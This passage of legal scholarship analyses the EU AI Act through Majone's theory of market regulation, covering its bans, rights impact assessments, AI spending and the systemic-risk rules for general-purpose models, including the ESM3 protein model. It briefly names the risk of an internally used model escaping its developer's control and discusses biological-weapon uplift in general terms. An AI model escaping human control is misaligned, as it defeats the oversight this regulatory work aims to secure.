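The difference matters most to people who want to complain. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, they can complain to a regulator, sue that regulator or sue the company. Such cases have given the Court of Justice many chances to protect people's rights. The AI Act lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, and some can demand an explanation of a decision, but it creates no right to sue the provider or the authority. The GDPR and the Charter still apply, as Kaminski and Selbst acknowledge, and this partly justifies the product approach. That justification is weaker when the unfairness does not involve personal data.

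Marco Almada and Anca Radu warn that this weakness could spread abroad. Companies that want access to the EU's large market may follow its rules everywhere, and other governments may copy them, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Most countries, unlike the EU, have a general power to legislate on rights, so by copying the Act they would import its weak protection without the EU's reason for it. Almada and Radu expect the effect to be limited, since a company can obey a ban in Europe and keep selling the same system elsewhere.

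According to *Brussels effect or experimentalism*, it is too soon to judge whether the Act has set a worldwide standard. The postponement of the high-risk rules delays an answer further. The EU has not relied only on exporting the Act. Vanhoonacker and colleagues report that the Commission helped keep private companies within the scope of the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI and human rights.

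### Bans on some uses

If regulation should serve only efficiency, lawmakers should ban a product only when its harms outweigh its benefits and a milder rule would not work. The Act's bans go further. For example, employers may not use AI to read workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, even if the system is accurate. According to Paul, the Commission treated the uses it wanted to ban as matters of deep conflict over values.

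Majone's defenders could answer that most of these harms fall on people who take no part in the sale. When an employer buys an emotion-recognition system, for example, its workers bear the consequences, much as a factory's pollution harms its neighbours. The newest ban, which covers non-consensual sexual images, fits this argument well. Common bans also save companies from having to comply with different national ones. Kaminski and Selbst add that the bans are narrow and that almost all of them respond to particular news stories, so they hardly amount to a general theory of rights.

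This answer works for some of the bans, but if every wrong done to a third party counts as a market failure, the efficiency rule no longer excludes anything. Social scoring by a public authority is a particularly poor fit, because the main objection is to the state ranking its citizens, whether or not the ranking is efficient. A better defence is that Majone left conflicts of value to elected politicians, and the Parliament and the Council adopted these bans. But accepting this defence means accepting that the Act does more than correct market failures.

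### Fundamental rights impact assessments

Article 27 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires certain organisations to assess how a high-risk system will affect fundamental rights before they first use it. This duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. They must identify who is likely to be affected, what harm those people may suffer and what they will do if that harm occurs, and then report the results to the market surveillance authority.

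This duty is unusual in a product law because it falls on the user, not the maker. The Commission's draft, like most product law, required only providers to reduce risks. The EU's data protection regulators objected that users are sometimes better placed to do so, and called the draft's failure to mention affected people a "blind spot".

A defender of Majone can point out that the assessment changes little. Gauci, a lawyer in Malta, compares it with its GDPR equivalent in *The European Union's AI Settlement*. Under the GDPR, an organisation that cannot reduce a high risk must consult the regulator before going ahead, but the AI Act's assessment has no such step. Building on work by Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, Gauci sees the Act as administrative risk management expressed in the language of rights. The duty to carry out the assessment also resembles what Majone wanted from those who hold power,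 that they give reasons others can check.

But a weak duty is not necessarily efficient. Gauci's comparison shows that the assessment leaves the product system dominant, which supports Majone's description of the EU, but it does not explain why the legislature added the duty. The regulators' objection explains the addition, and that objection concerned the people affected by AI rather than a failure in the AI market.

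### Public money for AI computing

The EU's spending on AI is the most serious problem for Majone's description. In 1990 the Community had too little money for an industrial policy. The pandemic recovery fund set aside up to €134 billion for digital projects between 2020 and 2026, according to a Commission figure cited by Krarup and Horst. *The Context and Future of the European Union A.I. Act 2024* (Yadav, 2025) cites a €200 billion AI investment package announced by Commission President Ursula von der Leyen. The EU also funds "AI factories", which give companies and researchers access to supercomputers, and it has relaxed its limits on national subsidies.

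None of this spending is in the AI Act, which extends the EU's power through rules at little cost to the budget. Majone claimed that the EU's power grows mainly in this way, not that the EU spends nothing. A defender of his theory might add that markets undersupply research because it benefits companies that did not pay for it, so public funding corrects a market failure.

The first reply is sound for the Act itself. The argument about research applies to only part of the spending, because computing time is not a public good. While one company uses a processor, another cannot. Vanhoonacker and colleagues link the investment mainly to rivalry with other powers and to Europe's wish to depend less on them. Investment for those reasons is closer to the industrial policy of Majone's positive state than to the correction of market failures.

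It is hard to tell from the headline figures how far the EU has moved in this direction. The €134 billion covers everything digital, from broadband to online government services, and the €200 billion includes private money that the Commission hopes to attract.

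## What market regulation can do about systemic AI risk

The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Gemini, address what it calls systemic risk. This includes dangers as grave as AI helping people make biological weapons, so these rules are the hardest test of what a market law can do.

### What the Act means by systemic risk

Article 3(65) of the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the Union market, because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably harm public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across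 the value chain", for instance from a model to the products that other companies build on it.

Read literally, this wording makes a pandemic a systemic risk because of its effect on the market. It probably partly reflects the Act's basis in Article 114, but it excludes little in practice, since any disaster on that scale would disrupt trade.

In finance, systemic risk is the risk that failures will spread between linked firms. One bank collapses, the banks that lent to it lose money, and some of them collapse too, although each looked sound on its own. Under the AI Act, a single model can pose a systemic risk without any such links. The two meanings overlap a little, because a flaw in one model can turn up in thousands of products at once, and the Act's preamble mentions chain reactions that could affect an entire city. But the Act gives each developer duties for its own model, so it is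 better suited to risks from a single model than to risks that spread between firms.

### The threshold, the duties and the Code of Practice

Capability is hard to measure, so the Act uses computing power as a stand-in. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (ten trillion trillion calculations with decimal numbers). By May 2025, about 20 models had exceeded this threshold, according to a count by the research group Epoch AI that Kaminski and Selbst cite.

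A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of passing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers reserve computing capacity well in advance, so they may have to give notice before training ends. They can try to show that their model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the European Commission, the criteria include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools.

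Article 55 gives the providers of these models four duties:

- They must test the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave.
- They must assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from its development, its sale or its use.
- They must keep track of serious incidents and report them to the AI Office.
- They must protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack and theft.

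A Code of Practice sets out the details. Independent experts drafted it with more than a thousand participants from companies, universities and civil society, and the Commission and a board of member states' representatives approved it on 1 August 2025. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not follow the Code must show the Commission that it complies with the Act in another adequate way.

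Kaminski and Selbst argue that the chapter on general-purpose models, which the legislature added after ChatGPT appeared, departs from the Act's product-safety core. The chapter imitates some of the core's concepts but relies on different institutions. General-purpose models do not go through conformity assessment, and the Commission supervises them instead of national authorities. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, identify the underlying difficulty: a technology without a specific purpose does not fit into risk categories based on purpose.

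### An objection to product law

The main objection to regulating such models through the market runs as follows:

1. Product law acts when somebody sells a thing that has an intended purpose.
2. Some of the gravest AI risks arise before a sale, without any sale, or from no purpose that anybody intended.
3. Product law therefore misses those risks.

The first premise describes the high-risk rules well, but it is wrong about purpose for general-purpose models, because Article 55 applies to a model based on what it can do. If a chatbot could help someone make a nerve agent, its developer must deal with that risk even though nobody built the chatbot for that purpose.

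The premise is closer to the truth about sale. Article 55 covers risks from development, and the preamble calls for precautions throughout a model's life, but Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The most likely reading is that the duties begin when the model is sold, but then also cover what happened before the sale. On this reading, if thieves copy a half-trained model in March, the company must answer for its security if it launches the model in June, but may never have had a duty to protect it if the launch is cancelled.

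A company that plans to launch a model in Europe therefore has to test and secure it beforehand. The objection is overstated for risks that arise before a sale, if the model is eventually sold.

### A model that never leaves the laboratory

A developer may keep its most capable model to itself and use it to write software or design the next model. Such a model could still escape the developer's control or be stolen.

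The relevant passage is Recital 97, in the Act's preamble. Recitals are not binding, but the Court of Justice uses them to interpret EU law. Recital 97 exempts models that a company uses purely internally from the duties, provided that the use is not essential to a product or service for others and does not affect people's rights. It adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) accordingly states that these models are not exempt. The Commission's *General FAQ* on its later guidelines confirms that the rules can apply to internal processes that are essential to a service or affect the rights of people in the EU. If a company uses an unreleased model to run a service that it sells to Europeans, the rules very probably apply.

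The Act's rules for general-purpose models may not apply to a model used only for research. Recital 97 and the binding definition in Article 3(63) exclude models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and a developer could argue that this exclusion covers using a model to design the next one. Two other passages suggest that the Act could still apply. The preamble keeps AI systems used to carry out research within the law, unless they were developed solely for scientific research, and the Act also covers systems that a company supplies for its own use in the Union. But both passages concern AI systems, whereas for general-purpose models Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market.

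Only the Court of Justice can settle this. The Act as now written would probably not cover a laboratory in California that never offers its model in Europe and uses it only for research in the United States, so the objection succeeds in that case.

### A model that designs proteins

ESM3, from the American company EvolutionaryScale, works with proteins much as a chatbot works with text. A scientist enters part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model fills in the rest. Researchers can use it to design vaccines and treatments. The smallest version, with 1.4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), is free to download.

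Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, compared ESM3's abilities with the seven steps from planning a biological attack to carrying it out. They judged that ESM3 could make four of the steps easier, including designing the agent and turning it into a weapon. They call these judgements subjective and did not test them experimentally. They also cite researchers who think today's biological tools add little to the real danger, because an attacker still needs materials and a laboratory.

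ESM3 seems to fall outside the Act's systemic-risk rules. These rules cover only general-purpose models, which must display "significant generality", a term the Act does not define. One recital suggests that a billion parameters may be enough, which would include ESM3. But under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the signs of a general-purpose model are more than 10^23 training operations and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text, whereas ESM3 generates proteins.

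Qureshi and colleagues put its training at about 10^24 operations, between the two thresholds. They attribute this figure to the smallest version, but it fits only the largest. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data). The smallest version has 1.4 billion parameters, and they report 771 billion tokens, which gives about 6.5 × 10^21 operations. This version, which anyone can download, is therefore probably below even the lower threshold.

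This case is a weaker objection to market regulation than it first appears. ESM3 has users, and the Act treats free supply in the course of business like a sale. The gap comes from the definition of a general-purpose model, and the Commission could narrow the gap by rewriting its guidelines, which are not binding. It could also try to designate ESM3 as a systemic risk directly, since the Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences. Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to do both. They also suggest amending the Act so that models can count as systemic risks without being general-purpose, or using export controls.

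### A military model

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act does not apply even when a ministry buys targeting software from a private company at a market price. The European Parliament and Council justified the exclusion on the grounds that the treaties leave national security to the member states alone and that public international law is a better framework for the use of lethal force. This gap therefore comes from the limits of the EU's powers, so regulating AI as something other than a product would not close it.

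The Act's military exclusion is narrower than it sounds. If police use a military system for ordinary law enforcement, the Act applies to it. If a company sells the same general-purpose model to banks and to an army, Article 55 still applies to the model, but not to the army's targeting system. A model built only for an army would probably be excluded.

### Harms that a recall cannot undo

Product law relies partly on recalling faulty products. The Act counts disabling an AI system as a recall, and Article 93 lets the Commission seek the recall of a general-purpose model. How much a recall helps depends on how the harm occurs.

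Take two invented risks. One is a fault that injures 20 people a week for 50 weeks. The other is a 1 in 10,000 chance, over the same period, of a disaster that injures ten million people at once. Both have an expected harm (probability multiplied by severity) of 1,000 injuries. Now suppose the authorities recall the product five weeks after the first injury.

| | Steady fault | Single disaster |
|---|---|---|
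| Probability | Certain | 1 in 10,000 |
| People injured without a recall | 1,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected injuries without a recall | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People injured despite a recall | 100 | 10,000,000 |
| Expected injuries with a recall | 100 | 1,000 |

The recall prevents nine-tenths of the harm from the fault but none of the harm from the disaster, so the risk of disaster needs far more attention before sale. Recall is even less effective for models that anyone can download, because no authority can retrieve the copies.

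The Act leaves room to treat the two risks differently. Article 3(2) defines risk as the "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, not as their product. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) show in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* that if regulators multiply the two, a very unlikely catastrophe may come out as a minimal risk. Regulators could instead look at severity first and consider probability only for harms that are severe enough. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies this approach, because it bans some uses however rarely they do harm. Their argument concerns the Act's risk levels for AI systems, but the same definition applies to the whole law.

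They also warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method makes their risk look small. A developer that counts only past events could put the probability of an AI-assisted biological attack at zero.

Under the AI Act, developers assess their own models. Article 55 requires tests, and the preamble expects them particularly before the first sale but leaves open whether outsiders take part. Software that reads hospital scans needs a certificate from an outside body, but a model that could help someone start an epidemic does not. Market regulation could be stricter. Medicines are also products, and the European Medicines Agency assesses new ones before companies may sell them. The legislature therefore chose not to require prior approval for AI models, although market regulation would have allowed it.

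### The case for regulating the sale

Regulating sales gives the EU influence over companies it could not otherwise reach. Most leading developers are American or Chinese, and European inspectors have no authority over a training run in Texas. But the Act applies to anyone who places a model on the Union market, wherever they are based. Foreign providers must first appoint a representative in the EU who keeps the technical documentation for ten years and answers to the AI Office. A company that wants European customers thus has to test its model for dangers that would extend beyond Europe.

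This influence depends on how much the company wants to sell in Europe. A developer can launch elsewhere first, and a pathogen designed with its model could reach Europe before the model is released there. Kaminski and Selbst also ask what will happen if American and Chinese companies ignore the Act. The EU might lose their products, or its regulators might weaken the rules to keep them.

Majone's standard also supports strict rules, because severe harm to third parties is a market failure. When a developer sells a model that makes cyberattacks easier, the developer and its customers benefit, but a hospital that loses its computers in an attack pays for the damage. Making developers liable would help, but the Commission withdrew its proposed AI liability directive in 2025, and a large enough disaster would cost more than any company could pay. The systemic-risk rules are therefore easier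 to defend as a correction of market failure than the ban on social scoring is.

But this argument justifies regulating dangerous models even if nobody sells them. Governments license laboratories that handle deadly viruses even when those laboratories sell nothing. If the EU required a similar licence to train or use the most powerful models, it would cover a research model in Europe but not one in California. The EU would have to show that such a law genuinely served the single market, as the tobacco case requires, or find another basis in the treaties.

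### Who enforces the rules

National authorities mostly enforce the Act's high-risk rules, so they can still be lenient towards domestic firms, which Majone wanted delegation to prevent. For general-purpose models, the Act gives the Commission exclusive power of enforcement, which it exercises through the AI Office.

The negotiations of autumn 2023 suggest why this might matter. Gstrein and colleagues report that France, Germany, Italy and Spain were among the governments that challenged the Parliament's approach, which put more weight on fundamental rights. General-purpose AI was one of the most disputed subjects until the two sides reached a deal on 8 December, after a 36-hour session. France is home to Mistral AI, and a French regulator supervising that company would face the temptation Majone described, which central enforcement removes. This does not prove that governments delegated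 for that reason. Kaminski and Selbst offer a simpler explanation, which is that the Act treats these models as inherently transnational.

The AI Office is well protected from national governments, which was Majone's main concern in 1994, but it is not independent of the Commission. It has no separate legal existence, since Article 3(47) defines it as a function of the Commission and treats every reference to the Office as a reference to the Commission. The Commission also promotes AI investment and negotiates trade with the United States, so it may have reasons to go easy on an American developer, or on a European one it hopes will catch up. Majone's model of an independent regulator, with one main task and some distance from politicians, would require an agency outside the Commission.

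The drafting of the Code shows both the pressure and some resistance to it. Kaminski and Selbst cite a report that model developers had privileged access to the latest draft, and several American companies indicated they would not sign. The Commission still completed the Code. Kaminski and Selbst doubt that it will always defend rights so firmly, because the Court of Justice has twice struck down data-transfer arrangements that the Commission negotiated with the United States. Those rulings also show that the Court can check the Commission, as Majone wanted. A panel of independent scientists can also alert the Office to dangerous models, although the Commission decides what to do about them.

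The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. It can now demand documents, evaluate models itself and impose fines. It can also request remedies and, after a "structured dialogue" with the provider, make them binding. The Commission has had these powers for only four months, too short a period to show how strict its AI Office will be, especially with companies that European businesses depend on.

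As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for harmonised standards for these models, according to the European Parliament. The Commission directs companies to the Code and presents it as a comparable tool. But only a harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity, so the Office need not assume that a company that follows the Code has obeyed the law. This discretion is useful when models change faster than standards bodies work, because the Office can ask for more if a new model proves more dangerous than the Code's drafters expected. It also gives companies something to bargain over.
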